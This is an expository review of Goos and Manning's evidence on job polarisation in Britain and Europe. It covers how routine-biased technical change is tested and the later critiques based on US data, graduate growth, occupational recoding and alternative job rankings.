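# Alan Manning's evidence on job polarisation: the critiques, and its use in debates about AI and work

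## What Goos and Manning found in Britain

Job polarisation occurs when the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations each take a larger share of employment and the occupations in between take a smaller one. Alan Manning, a labour economist at the London School of Economics, and Maarten Goos, then his colleague there, showed that this had been happening in Britain since the 1970s and gave the pattern its name. In *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, Goos and Manning (2003) also proposed that it was happening because machines were taking over routine work, which was mostly in the middle of the pay scale.

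The full argument is that technology replaces routine tasks, this reduces the number of middling jobs, and wage inequality changes as a result. Each of these claims can be true or false separately, which matters to anyone applying the argument to artificial intelligence.

Part of Goos and Manning's finding matched an older argument. In 1988 the American economists Barry Bluestone and Bennett Harrison had argued that low-wage jobs were multiplying while middle-wage ones shrank. Most labour economists came to the opposite view, that low-skilled workers were struggling because there were too few low-skilled jobs.

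### Two accounts of what technology does

That view rested on the hypothesis of skill-biased technical change, which holds that the more skilled workers are, the more technology raises demand for them. Economists had used it mainly to explain why wages were growing more unequal. But if pay is a fair guide to skill, the hypothesis also implies that the better paid an occupation is, the faster its employment should grow.

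In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) started instead by asking what computers do. They called a task routine if a machine can carry it out by following explicit programmed rules. Such a task can be manual, like moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line, or mental, like much of a bookkeeper's work. Whether a task is routine does not depend on how hard a person finds it. Most adults can drive through city traffic, for example, but the paper classed this as nonroutine because nobody at the time could write down the rules for doing it.

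Their model gives output as Q = (R + C)^(1−β) · N^β, where R is routine labour, N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, computers can perfectly substitute for workers in routine tasks, and the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of the computing that would replace it. As computing gets cheaper, that wage falls and the total amount of routine work done rises, which makes nonroutine work more productive. People who can do either kind switch to nonroutine work, leaving fewer in routine jobs.

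To test this, Autor and colleagues used the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to score American occupations on a scale where the average for 1960 was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score fell by 8.7 points for routine mental tasks and by 4.3 for routine manual tasks. It rose by 6.8 points for analytical tasks and by 11.5 for managing and dealing with people.

The model does not predict that badly paid jobs will grow. It leaves out nonroutine manual work, on the grounds that computers neither replace it nor help it much, and in the American data the occupations heavy in such work made up a shrinking share of employment in every decade from 1960. Goos and Manning (2004) made the link to polarisation in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, the working paper that contains their detailed results, by asking where routine tasks fell on the pay scale.

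Goos and Manning split workers into thirds by the pay of their occupations, and called the groups lousy, middling and lovely jobs. In the middle third, 63% were in jobs needing above-average routine mental skill, compared with 37% in the bottom third and 43% in the top. For routine manual skill, the figures were 58% in the middle, 28% at the bottom and 35% at the top. Nonroutine manual work was most common at the bottom, and nonroutine mental work was overwhelmingly at the top. If machines take over routine tasks, employment should grow at both ends and shrink in the middle. Economists first called this hypothesis routinisation and now mostly call it routine-biased technical change.

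Those percentages describe American workers, with task scores from 1977 and wages from 1983, and Goos and Manning assumed that British occupations involved much the same tasks. More than a third of the workers at the bottom were also in routine-heavy jobs, so the concentration is a matter of degree.

### Ranking jobs by pay

The two hypotheses agree about lovely jobs. They part company over the lousy ones, so that is where a test has to look.

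Goos and Manning divided British employment into about 370 occupations and ranked them by median hourly wage at the start of the period. The wages came from the New Earnings Survey, in which employers report the pay of everyone whose National Insurance number ends in 14. That survey misses many part-timers and people who have just changed jobs. So they also counted workers in the Labour Force Survey, which is smaller but closer to a random sample, and which gave them the years 1979 to 1999. They then fitted a curve:

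change in log employment = b0 + b1·w + b2·w²

Here w is the log of an occupation's initial median wage. Under skill-biased technical change, the curve should climb throughout. Goos and Manning's estimates from the Labour Force Survey give a U instead, because b1 is negative (−4.541) and b2 is positive (2.107). The bottom of the U is where the slope, b1 + 2·b2·w, equals zero. That gives w = 4.541 / 4.214, or about 1.08, which is an hourly wage of about 2.94 in the paper's units. Growth was therefore weakest in jobs paying slightly less than the overall median of 3.05.

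About 53% of workers were in occupations to the left of that point, where better pay went with slower growth. The two coefficients cannot give the share of workers in shrinking jobs. The 53% figure is sensitive to how employment is measured. When Goos and Manning counted hours worked instead of workers, the low point moved only to about 2.80, but the share to the left of it dropped to 28%. The U remained, so part-time work does not explain it. It also appears for men alone. For women alone, it is not statistically significant across occupations, but it is when Goos and Manning split each occupation by industry.

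Goos and Manning tested whether the arrival of more women in the workforce could have produced the pattern. They let the numbers of men and women of each age change as they actually had, but kept the mix of occupations within each group fixed. The resulting curve had less than a fifth of the actual curvature.

Some of the occupations behind the curve, from best to worst paid:

| Occupation | Median hourly wage, 1979 | Workers, 1979 | Workers, 1999 | Change |
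|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 5.01 | 34,009 | 171,769 | +405% |
| Management consultants and business analysts | 4.75 | 18,811 | 81,803 | +335% |
| Grinding machine setters and operators | 3.56 | 56,426 | 8,164 | −86% |
| Print compositors and preparers | 3.40 | 48,878 | 12,162 | −75% |
| *All occupations* | 3.05 | 24,332,613 | 27,343,467 | +12% |
| Care assistants and attendants | 2.35 | 103,837 | 539,407 | +419% |
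| Cleaners | 2.13 | 854,535 | 649,362 | −24% |
| Sales assistants | 1.94 | 954,200 | 1,321,251 | +38% |

Care assistants were the fastest-growing sizeable occupation in Britain, which fits poorly with the view that technology favours more skilled workers at every level. Educational assistants and hospital ward assistants were also in the top ten. The other seven were well-paid occupations, mostly in computing, finance and management.

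Coalface workers are one exception. They earned more in 1979 than software engineers did, and their numbers fell by 93%, a decline that is hard to attribute to computers.

Growth in the lowest-paid jobs was much weaker than the word "polarisation" suggests. Of the ten lowest-paid occupations of considerable size, four shrank. Total employment in the ten rose by 15%, only slightly faster than the 12% for all jobs, which raised their share of employment from 10.5% to 10.8%. Care assistants, whose pay was slightly too high for that list, added more jobs than all ten combined.

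Broader occupational groups show a similar pattern. In the Labour Force Survey, the share of employment held by managers, professionals and associate professionals rose by 13.8 percentage points between 1979 and 1999, while the share held by craft workers, machine operatives and clerks fell by 15.2. The three worst-paid groups together gained only 1.4 points, because a loss among unskilled manual workers cancelled most of the gain in personal services and sales. In the New Earnings Survey, the gain at the bottom was nearer 3 points, which is still small beside the gain at the top. Goos and Manning themselves describe the pattern as J-shaped.

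They also tried a method that allows for the spread of pay within each occupation. It assigns each occupation's growth or decline to the points on the pay scale where its workers stood in 1976. By this measure, employment up to 1995 grew only below the 11th percentile of wages and above the 86th. It grew by between 35% and 45% at the very top and by between 8% and 20% near the bottom.

Goos and Manning used an idea from the economist William Baumol to explain why lousy jobs grew even though computers do nothing for them. When productivity rises quickly in factories and slowly in services, employment shifts towards services. Nobody had found a way to mechanise the work of a care assistant, so more demand for care meant more care assistants. Both computers and the shift between industries affected clerks. The clerical share of employment fell by 5.4 percentage points within industries, but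 the growth of office-heavy industries added back 3.3 points.

Rising education levels still give defenders of skill-biased technical change a good argument. British workers became much better qualified over these years, and most of the increase happened within occupations, including the worst-paid ones. The jobs themselves may have become more demanding, or people with qualifications may have been taking lousy jobs because there were fewer middling ones. Goos and Manning did not settle the question, and surveys from 1986 and 2001 give some support to both explanations. In every broad occupation, the qualifications needed to get the job went up, and so did the share of workers who thought those qualifications unnecessary for doing it.

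### From the mix of jobs to the spread of wages

Growth in both lovely and lousy jobs should widen the wage distribution, even if no job's pay changes. To measure by how much, Goos and Manning used two differences in log wages. The 90/50 gap is between the earner nine-tenths of the way up the distribution and the one in the middle, and the 50/10 gap is between the one in the middle and the one a tenth of the way up. Both gaps widened considerably in Britain between 1976 and 1995.

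Goos and Manning started with the workers of 1976 and their wages that year. They weighted each worker by employment in their job in a later year divided by employment in that job in 1976, so someone in an occupation that doubled in size counted twice. They then recalculated the wage percentiles. Because wages were held at their 1976 levels, any widening came only from changes in the mix of jobs. This widening equalled 33% of the actual rise in the 50/10 gap and 54% of the actual rise in the 90/50 gap.

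Goos and Manning (2007) give the same result as one-third and one-half in *Lousy and lovely jobs*, the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. They are slightly more cautious there about the cause, adding that, besides routinisation, "other factors may also be important".

This accounting exercise does not show what each job would have paid if the middling jobs had survived. When Goos and Manning also let the median wage of each job change, the explained shares rose to 51% and 79%, but the increase comes from changes in pay between jobs, not changes in the number of each job. The better the job, the faster its pay grew, so pay in lousy jobs fell behind even pay in the shrinking middling ones. Britain therefore had job polarisation without wage polarisation, which would have meant wages growing faster at the top and bottom than in the middle.

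### Sixteen countries, and offshoring as a rival cause

Britain was unusual in having a very large rise in inequality. In *Job Polarization in Europe* (2009), Goos, Manning and Salomons looked for the same pattern in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2006. They ranked 21 broad occupations by average European pay. On average across the countries, the share of hours worked rose by 1.6 percentage points in the four lowest-paid occupations, fell by 7.8 points in the nine middle-paid ones and rose by 6.2 points in the eight highest-paid.

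Middle-paid occupations lost share in all 16 countries. Goos and colleagues compared each end with the middle, and by that standard nearly all the countries polarised. By a stricter standard, under which both ends must gain share, their figures give eight countries, including Britain, Germany and Spain. In Austria, Denmark, France, Italy and Luxembourg the low-paid share fell and only the high-paid share grew, which is called occupational upgrading. In Finland, Ireland and Portugal the high-paid share fell. Britain's figures also differ from the earlier ones, with gains of 5.8 points at the bottom and 4.6 at the top, though the occupations are far coarser than the original 370.

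Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, extended the data to 2010 and compared routine-biased technical change with a second possible cause, offshoring (moving work to other countries). They calculated an index of each occupation's routine intensity as the log of its routine task score minus the logs of its abstract and manual scores. For offshoring, they used trained coders' ratings of how easily each occupation's work could move abroad. Goos and colleagues checked these ratings against 415 news reports of European companies that had moved jobs abroad, and the two agreed reasonably well.

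Their model accounts for much of the polarisation, both within and between industries, mainly through the routineness of jobs. In an earlier version, *Explaining Job Polarization in Europe*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2010) called routineness the most important single factor and found that offshoring had a much smaller effect. The two are hard to separate because routine jobs also tend to be the ones that can move abroad (the correlation between the measures is 0.46). But in *Looking through the hourglass*, a report for the British think tank the Resolution Foundation, Gardiner and Corlett (2015) reran the model on UK data alone from 1993 to 2014. Routineness was again by far the stronger predictor.

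The European work also explained how a machine in one job affects employment in another, which the British study had not done. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011), in *Explaining job polarization*, use the example of hamburgers. If a new technique halves the labour needed to make a patty, hamburgers get cheaper, people buy more of them, and bakers have to make more buns. Employment in bun-making rises although bun-making itself hasn't changed, and patty-makers lose fewer jobs than the technique alone would imply. In the European data this effect partly offset polarisation, because demand shifted towards the products that routinisation had made cheaper, and this restored some of the middling jobs lost to routinisation.

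## Does replacing routine work explain the changes in jobs and pay?

Goos and Manning themselves reported a problem with their explanation. If machines had shifted demand from middling jobs to lousy ones, pay in lousy jobs should have gained on pay in middling jobs. Instead, it fell further behind in Britain. Between 1976 and 1995, pay grew roughly 2.5 percentage points more in an occupation that had started by paying 10% more. They looked for a bend in this relationship, which would have meant pay was also growing quickly at the bottom, and found none.

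### More jobs at lower pay

In a competitive labour market, an occupation's supply curve gives the number of people willing to do the job at each level of pay relative to other jobs. Employers who want more care assistants have to offer more to attract them, so employment and relative pay rise together. Both rose in lovely jobs, but in lousy jobs employment rose while relative pay fell. Higher demand cannot raise employment and lower relative pay unless the supply curve slopes backwards, so that cutting pay makes more people want the work. Goos and Manning thought such a curve possible but not very plausible.

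The alternative explanation is that the supply curve moved, with more people willing to take lousy jobs at any given wage. Rising education should have made fewer people willing to take them. The growing number of women in work explained little of the U-shape, and probably less than the calculation suggests, because it assumes that the additional women took the jobs women used to do, when they were in fact entering better ones. Immigration was too small to matter, since the foreign-born share of the labour force had risen by less than two percentage points from 7.3% in 1979.

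That left the possibility that the market was not competitive. British unions had weakened, minimum wages (never very strong) had declined, and the government now raised welfare benefits in line with prices instead of wages. Any of these could lower pay at the bottom without a change in technology, and American research had already found that unions and the minimum wage explained much of the change in the lower half of the wage distribution. Part of the rise in British inequality may therefore have little to do with routine work. Goos and Manning did not estimate how large that part was, and left the question to another paper.

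### The American challenge

Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) raised a broader objection, using American data, in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*. They worked at two Washington think tanks, the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for Economic and Policy Research. They had "no strong views" on whether job polarisation had happened and accepted that technology had changed the mix of jobs. But they disputed that this explained American wage inequality, which they blamed on weaker unions, an eroded minimum wage, deregulation, globalisation and high unemployment.

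They were challenging the "tasks framework", which the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had built to explain a change in American wage inequality. In the early 1980s the 90/50 and 50/10 gaps both widened. After about 1987 the 90/50 gap kept widening, but the 50/10 gap stopped growing and then narrowed. Steadily rising demand for skill cannot explain this pattern, but computers replacing routine work could in principle, because workers in the middle would lose ground to those at both the top and the bottom. In this account, technology changes how many people each occupation employs, which changes what the occupation pays and, in turn, the overall spread of wages.

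The decline in middle-wage jobs fits the timing of the rise in inequality badly. Acemoglu and Autor's own figures show middle-wage occupations losing share throughout the period from 1959 to 2007, and figures from Autor and David Dorn take the decline back to 1950. Blue-collar jobs shrank faster in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s than afterwards. Yet inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. The loss of middle-wage jobs may still have contributed if stronger unions and a higher minimum wage had masked its effect until then, but in that case changes in unions and the minimum wage would explain the timing.

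The later reversal in the 50/10 gap, which was sharpest among women, is even harder for the framework to explain. Among American women, the median earner made 1.47 times as much as the earner at the 10th percentile in 1979 and 1.91 times as much in 1988. The gap then narrowed. If demand for low-paid service work had caused this narrowing, service occupations should have begun to grow as a share of women's employment. Instead, their share fell faster as low-paid women caught up, by 0.09 percentage points a year in the early 1990s compared with 0.03 points a year in the 1980s.

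Acemoglu and Autor had found a matching change in employment. In their data, better-paid occupations grew faster in the 1980s, and polarisation began in the 1990s. Mishel and colleagues traced much of this contrast to 1983, when the main American labour survey changed how it classified occupations. They replaced the jump in that year with the average change in the two years on either side. Employment in the lowest-paid occupations then did better than in the middle in the 1980s as well, when low-paid workers' wages were falling behind. Similar changes in jobs therefore went with opposite changes in wages in the two decades.

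Mishel and colleagues also tested the links directly. They ranked American occupations by pay and compared the change in employment at each point in the ranking with the change in pay. Changes in employment explained about 1% of the variation in pay growth in the 1980s and less than 1% in the 1990s. In the 2000s the relationship was slightly negative, though not statistically significant. Changes in occupations' pay, in turn, explained only 11.7% of the changes in the overall wage distribution in the 1980s and under 3% in each later period.

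They conceded that the explanation fits the bottom of the distribution in the 1990s. Pay rose fastest in the lowest-paid occupations, and employment held up better there than in the middle. But the best-paid occupations had some of the smallest pay rises of the decade, even though the best-paid individuals had the largest.

### Where displaced workers go

Autor (2014) gave a good reason why jobs and pay might not grow together. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, he argued that changes in pay depend on whether computers make the remaining work more productive, how much more of it customers then buy, and how easily new workers can enter.

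All three favour professionals. Computers give doctors and lawyers more information, demand for their services has kept growing, and training new ones takes years. Cleaners and care assistants gain little from computers. Demand for their work rises as people get richer, but almost anyone can do these jobs without much training, including people who have lost routine jobs. Autor therefore concluded that job polarisation should not generally lead to wage polarisation, except when workers are scarce, as they were in America in the late 1990s.

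In the 2000s American service jobs multiplied while their pay fell. Autor's "strong hunch" was that former routine workers, and young people who would once have become routine workers, were competing for these jobs. Three studies he cited had found such a movement. If supply and demand are both shifting, an occupation's employment and pay need not be simply correlated, so the 1% result is weaker evidence than it looks. But this argument does not fix the problem with the framework's account of the 50/10 gap. If low-paid workers gained in the 1990s because labour was scarce, then scarcity explains much of the change in that gap.

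It also doesn't fully solve the British puzzle. An inflow of displaced workers can explain why pay in lousy jobs failed to rise. But if people leave middling jobs because pay there has dropped, that pay must have dropped by more than pay in the lousy jobs they move to. For pay in lousy jobs to fall behind pay in middling ones, employers must have cut middling jobs while protecting the pay of those who stayed, or the averages must be misleading.

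Average pay can easily mislead. Suppose a firm has five clerks on £10 an hour and five on £14, an average of £12. It dismisses the five lower-paid clerks and cuts the others' pay to £13. Average pay for clerks has risen by £1, although every clerk who kept their job took a pay cut.

Researchers can correct for this by following the same people over time. Jin (2022), in *Occupational polarisation and endogenous task-biased technical change*, reviews several attempts. Böhm and colleagues did this for Germany in 2019 and found that the price of an occupation's skills rose and fell with its employment, the relationship missing from the American averages. For Britain between 1991 and 2008, Cavaglia and Etheridge found that pay for a given amount of professional and managerial work rose by about 13%, with no clear change for other kinds of work. Jin also lists American studies, including one by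 Böhm from 2020, in which pay in the more routine occupations fell relative to other occupations.

The correction therefore undermines the simple correlation test and supports the view that demand for lovely jobs rose in Britain, but it has not shown that pay for routine work fell there.

Another of Mishel and colleagues' objections holds up better. Autor and Dorn had argued that low-paid service occupations account for much of the polarisation at the bottom of the American labour market. Excluding police officers, firefighters and other public safety workers, these occupations made up less than 13% of employment in 2007, only 2.1 percentage points more than in 1979. Nearly all their pay growth came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat. Displaced workers might explain the falling pay that followed, but service occupations are a small group that grew slowly, so they are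 unlikely to have caused large swings in the 50/10 gap.

None of this refutes Goos and Manning's estimate of how far the changing mix of jobs widened British inequality, because that estimate does not depend on changes in employment affecting pay. Mishel and colleagues noted that growth in well-paid jobs could widen inequality by changing the mix, but they were testing the tasks framework, in which inequality widens through changes in pay.

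America and Britain may also differ. In America, Mishel and colleagues found that a large and growing share of the rise in inequality occurred within detailed occupations. In Britain, Goos and Manning could explain almost two-thirds of the variation in hourly pay using age, sex, industry and occupation, and the unexplained part accounted for only a third of the rise in inequality. They suspected that much of the contrast with American research came from their more detailed controls.

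### The growth in graduates

The expansion of higher education is a rival explanation for the changes in British jobs. Reforms in the late 1980s led to a 93% rise in participation between 1988 and 1996, compared with 15% in the United States. If firms create jobs to suit the workers available, more graduates could mean more lovely jobs and fewer middling ones. Goos and Manning had considered a model of this kind, by Acemoglu, and doubted that it could explain which occupations grew and shrank.

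Salvatori (2018), in *The anatomy of job polarisation in the UK*, extended their analysis to 2012 and sorted workers into 48 groups by education, age, sex and immigrant status. The method splits the change in each part of the pay scale into two components. The first is the change that would have happened if the groups had changed in size but each had kept its old spread across jobs. The second comes from changes in the jobs each group does.

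| Occupations by 1979 pay | Change in share of employment, 1979–2012 (points) | Due to the changing mix of workers | Due to similar workers doing different jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | +15.7 | +16.2 | −0.4 |
| Middle three-fifths | −19.3 | −7.2 | −12.0 |
| Bottom fifth | +3.5 | −8.9 | +12.4 |

Over 80% of the employment share that middling jobs lost went to jobs at the top, and the changing mix of workers, mainly the growth in graduates, accounts for all of that gain. It does not explain the gain at the bottom, where more education should have reduced employment. British-born non-graduates contributed most to that gain, as they increasingly worked in lousy jobs instead of middling ones. Salvatori compared groups at different dates and did not follow individuals, but Autor's argument depends on this kind of shift from middling to lousy jobs.

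There was no job polarisation among graduates, although supporters of routine-biased technical change have cited polarisation within every skill group as evidence that technology is responsible.

Changes in the workforce explain more than half of the fall in routine work on two definitions of routine jobs, but only about a quarter on a third. They account for 13.2 of the 23.4 points lost on Acemoglu and Autor's broad classification, 10.5 of 15.7 on a measure from British skills surveys, and 3.4 of 12.7 on the index that Goos, Manning and Salomons used for Europe. They also explain less in the 1980s, before the universities expanded, accounting for 1.3 of the 5.9 points that middling jobs lost.

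The weakness of this accounting exercise is that it assumes additional graduates would find lovely jobs at the same rate as earlier ones. If employers had not wanted more managers and professionals, many of the new graduates would have ended up in lower-paid jobs. Salvatori acknowledged that the data cannot separate supply from demand.

Changes in pay are another reason to doubt that falling demand for routine work was the main force. In conference slides, Salvatori (2015) reported that pay across British occupations did not polarise in the 1980s, 1990s or 2000s. Clerical workers' pay did particularly well while clerical jobs were disappearing. By the 2000s, pay was growing faster in service occupations than in any other group, so the puzzle that Goos and Manning reported for 1976 to 1995 may not have lasted.

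Jin tried to explain both the jobs and the pay with a model in which firms choose their technology. Each of seven industries has an old technology and a new one, which use nine occupations in different proportions. When graduates become plentiful, a technology that relies on professionals becomes cheaper to run, so more firms adopt it. In a given industry, pay in occupation j relative to a reference occupation is:

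ln(p_j / p_1) = (ρ − 1) · ln(E_j / E_1) + (1 − ρ) · ln[(1 − s) · a_j + s · b_j]

Here p is pay for a given amount of work, E is the amount of work employed, s measures how far the industry has moved to the new technology, and a_j and b_j measure how heavily the old and new technologies rely on occupation j. Jin sets ρ at −0.1, using the European estimates of Goos and colleagues. If s stayed fixed, 10% more professional work would lower professionals' relative pay by about 10%. But s rises in response, which offsets some or all of that loss through the last term.

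This fits what happened to British graduates. Their share of the workforce roughly doubled, from about 20% in the early 1990s to over 40% in the mid-2010s, yet the proportion in managerial, professional and technical jobs stayed between about 75% and 80%. Jin also checked whether the relative pay of occupations fell when population changes increased the supply of people likely to enter them. There was no statistically significant fall in any of the seven industries.

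To measure the effect of supply, Jin let the workforce's skills change as they did between 1997 and 2015 and held everything else at its 1997 level. Supply alone produced between a third and two-thirds of the fall in routine manual jobs (skilled trades and machine operatives) and between a third and a half of the growth in managerial, professional and technical jobs. Shifts in demand between industries, mainly away from manufacturing, had effects of similar size when Jin tested them alone. The contributions overlap, so they cannot be added together.

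Jin's result is partly compatible with Goos and Manning's account, because the new technology in the model still replaces routine work. Jin differs in treating education policy, as well as cheaper machines, as a cause of the change. For the estimate, Jin measured the skills of graduates and non-graduates using people born in 1970 and assumed that these skills stayed the same as universities expanded. If the additional graduates were less skilled than earlier ones, the estimate overstates the effect of the supply of graduates.

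The growth in graduates does not explain the decline of clerical work either, where computers most obviously took over routine mental tasks. Jin's full model reproduces that decline, but when only the workforce's skills change, the share of employment in administrative and secretarial jobs rises.

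## Does the pattern survive other measures and later decades?

Economists arguing over the causes have so far assumed that middling jobs shrank while lovely and lousy jobs grew. This pattern was found by ranking occupations by average pay, mostly in data that ended before 2013. Researchers who sorted jobs differently or used later data have not always found it.

### Counting workers instead of occupations

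An occupation's average pay is a poor guide to what the people in it earn, so Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, sorted workers by their own wages rather than by their occupation's average. They found that only three of 330 American occupations in 1983 had an average wage as low as the wages of the lowest-paid tenth of workers. They also calculated that 86% of the rise in American wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 (measured as the variance of log hourly wages) occurred within occupations.

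Another measure uses four wage bands whose limits rise only with inflation. In 2018 dollars, the bottom band covers wages up to $11.71 an hour and the top band covers wages above $25.25. Each band held a quarter of American workers in 1979. By 2018 the top band held 35% and the bottom band 18%, which left 47% in the two middle bands, down from 50%. The middle shrank because more workers moved up out of it than moved up into it. This is not job polarisation, because the bottom band shrank as well.

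Women moved up the bands steadily until about 2003. Men moved down in the 1980s, regained some ground between 1992 and 2003, and moved little after that. Much of the overall improvement came from the workforce becoming older and better educated. When Hunt and Nunn held age and education at their 1979 levels, the bottom band grew considerably and the upper two shrank, which is a general downward shift rather than polarisation.

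Fixed bands, though, can hide growth in low-paid occupations when wages rise generally. Suppose everyone in a country gets a 20% pay rise after inflation. A cleaner who earned $10 an hour now earns $12 and leaves the bottom band, although the job is the same and the gap with better-paid workers is proportionally unchanged. Even if the number of cleaners grew at the same time, the bottom band could shrink. Something like this may have happened in America, where almost 70% of workers in the lowest-paid occupations earned bottom-band wages in the early 1970s, but only 50% did by 2018.

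Hunt and Nunn partly dealt with this by also measuring how far each wage was from the median, as a proportion of the median. That distance doesn't change if everyone's pay rises by the same percentage. Between 1973 and 2018, American wages above the median moved much further from it, while wages below it moved only very slightly further away. By either measure, then, pay spread out mainly in the upper half.

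But neither measure groups workers by the kind of work they do. A filing clerk and a cook may both earn $15 an hour, though only the clerk does the sort of work that Goos and Manning expected machines to take over. Occupations are therefore better for testing whether machines replace routine tasks, while individual wages are better for studying inequality. Goos and Manning used both when they estimated how the mix of jobs widened British inequality, because they accounted for the spread of pay within each occupation. Hunt and Nunn cite this as a way round the problem, and knew of no similar estimate for the United States.

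### When the job codes change

Hunt and Nunn's counts of occupations weaken the case for polarisation in the United States more than their other results do. The difficulty is that official definitions of occupations change.

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, including 100 cleaners and 50 better-paid caretakers. A new edition of the job codes moves 20 of the caretakers into the cleaners' category because they spend most of their time mopping floors. Cleaners' share of employment rises from 10% to 12%, and caretakers' share falls from 5% to 3%. Low-paid work seems to have grown at the expense of middle-paid work, although nobody has changed jobs.

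The US Census Bureau redefines its occupation codes about every ten years, and the changes it made for 2000 were especially large. For 2000 to 2002, the main American labour survey classified workers under both the old and new codes. Hunt and Nunn used this overlap to measure and remove the jump that the new codes caused in the data. They then tracked the occupations that had employed the lowest-paid 10% of workers in 1983. These occupations' share of employment had no trend until about 2002, rose until about 2012, levelled off, and then lost most of its gain.

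Hunt and Nunn also reproduced the error on purpose. Studies based on the census compare 1989, under the old occupation codes, with 1999, under the new ones. With consistent codes, the lowest-paid occupations barely gained share in the 1990s. When Hunt and Nunn switched to the new codes for the final year, those occupations appeared to grow considerably, much as in a chart Autor published in 2015.

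This is strong evidence that American economists dated the growth of low-paid jobs too early. Hunt and Nunn, who published a version of the paper in *Labour Economics* in 2022, also argue that computers cannot have caused both job polarisation and rising inequality in the United States, because computers had spread and inequality had risen long before 2002.

That goes too far if it means that machines were not replacing routine work. Hunt and Nunn agree that middle-paid occupations were losing share all along, which is the direct effect machines should have. Growth in low-paid jobs is an indirect effect that depends on where displaced workers go and what people buy. If low-paid jobs hold their share while middle-paid jobs lose theirs, low-paid jobs have still done better, which was the looser standard that Goos and colleagues applied to Europe.

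Rising education may also have hidden some growth in low-paid jobs. Jobs did polarise among Americans without a college degree, and Hunt and Nunn accept that better qualifications could have masked polarisation across the whole workforce, though they thought this difficult to test. Salvatori's British figures are consistent with the idea, since they show that the changing mix of workers held down the share of lousy jobs.

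The American codes do not affect Goos and Manning's British results. But Britain and the European Union have revised their own codes since 1999, which affects the later evidence.

### Ranking jobs by education or prestige

Sociologists have long objected to treating pay as the only measure of a good job. In *The Polarization Myth*, Oesch and Piccitto (2019) ranked occupations in four ways: by median hourly earnings, by their workers' average education, by prestige, and by how many workers said they were satisfied. Using the European Labour Force Survey, they divided occupations in Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom into fifths and followed each fifth from 1992 to 2015 (from 1997 in Sweden).

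Oesch and Piccitto ranked jobs by earnings, education, prestige and satisfaction. Germany, Spain and Sweden had occupational upgrading on all four rankings. The top fifth grew from 20% of employment to around 30%, and by more than that in Spain. The UK also had upgrading on every ranking except earnings, where both the top and bottom fifths grew, which is polarisation.

For Germany and Spain, this contradicts Goos and colleagues, whose figures for 1993 to 2006 showed both ends of the scale gaining share of employment. Oesch and Piccitto used much finer occupational categories than Goos and colleagues and ranked them separately for each country. They also included farm workers, a shrinking group at the bottom of the scale whom Goos and colleagues left out, but excluded anyone working under 20 hours a week. When they included German jobs of eight hours or more a week, the result was the same.

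In the UK, a few occupations account for the difference between the rankings. Personal care workers, whose numbers grew strongly, were in the bottom fifth by pay but the second-lowest fifth by education. Stock and transport clerks, whose numbers fell sharply, were in the second-lowest fifth by pay but the bottom fifth by education.

Such differences arise because pay and education rank many jobs differently. Many factory jobs need little formal education but pay middling wages because their workplaces have expensive machinery and strong unions. Many care jobs need more education than their pay suggests. If an economy loses assembly jobs and gains care jobs, it therefore has fewer middling jobs and more lousy ones when jobs are ranked by pay, but becomes slightly more skilled when skill is measured by education.

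Goos and Manning's claim about lousy and lovely jobs was about pay, and so was their estimate of how the mix of jobs affected inequality. Ranking jobs by earnings is the right test of both, since care work is badly paid whatever qualifications care workers have. The UK evidence supports both when jobs are ranked this way.

However, Goos and Manning also used the pay ranking as evidence against skill-biased technical change, and this works only if pay is a fair guide to skill. Oesch and Piccitto argue that if education is a better guide, the UK after 1992 fits the skill-biased hypothesis well, because jobs needing more skill grew and jobs needing less shrank. They add that in European surveys the most routine jobs tend to be the least skilled, not those in the middle. Polarisation by pay in the UK therefore does not necessarily refute the view that technology favours skilled workers.

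Education is also an imperfect measure. Oesch and Piccitto recorded the qualifications of the people in each occupation rather than those the work required. British surveys had already found that more workers thought their qualifications were unnecessary for their jobs. Still, ranking occupations by education weakens Goos and Manning's case against skill-biased technical change more than it weakens their description of British jobs.

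In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, Oesch and Piccitto suggested that polarisation in the UK and the US might be due more to education systems, wage-setting and migration policy than to technology. All four countries had access to similar machines, but only one polarised. Their explanation is reasonable for the bottom of the scale but accounts for less of the change in the middle, because production workers and office clerks lost employment share in all four.

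### The United States after 1999

Under the theory of routine-biased technical change, cheaper computers should keep raising demand for professionals and managers. In America, however, growth in the share of employment in high-wage occupations slowed sharply at the turn of the century. In *Don't Blame the Robots*, a version of their paper challenging the tasks framework, Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) report that this share rose from 29.3% in 1989 to 33.0% in 1999, but only to 34.0% by 2007.

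Autor found the same thing in more detailed data. Between 1999 and 2007, the best-paid fifth of American jobs did not increase its share of employment, while low-paid jobs gained share faster than before. Autor wrote that the U-shape had come to look more like a "downward ramp", with growth greatest at the bottom. The losses also reached better-paid work, as the highest-ranked occupations to lose share were near the 45th percentile of the pay ranking in the 1980s and above the 75th in the 2000s. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, Mishel welcomed Autor's figures as confirmation that jobs had not polarised in the 2000s.

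One explanation is that businesses needed many skilled people to install computers and reorganise work around them, and fewer once the systems were running. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argued that demand for mental work stopped rising and began to fall around 2000, and that highly skilled workers then took lower-skilled jobs and pushed less-educated workers out of them. Autor's figures fit this account. Between 1999 and 2012, the share of college-educated Americans in professional, technical and managerial jobs fell by more than a percentage point, and the share in manual service jobs rose by 1.5 points.

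Autor doubted that maturing computer technology was the cause, because investment in computers should then have levelled off. Instead it surged to nearly 5% of GDP in the late 1990s and fell by a percentage point between 2000 and 2002, which looked to him like a bubble bursting. The drop also counts against the idea that computers had started to replace professionals, since businesses would have been buying more computers.

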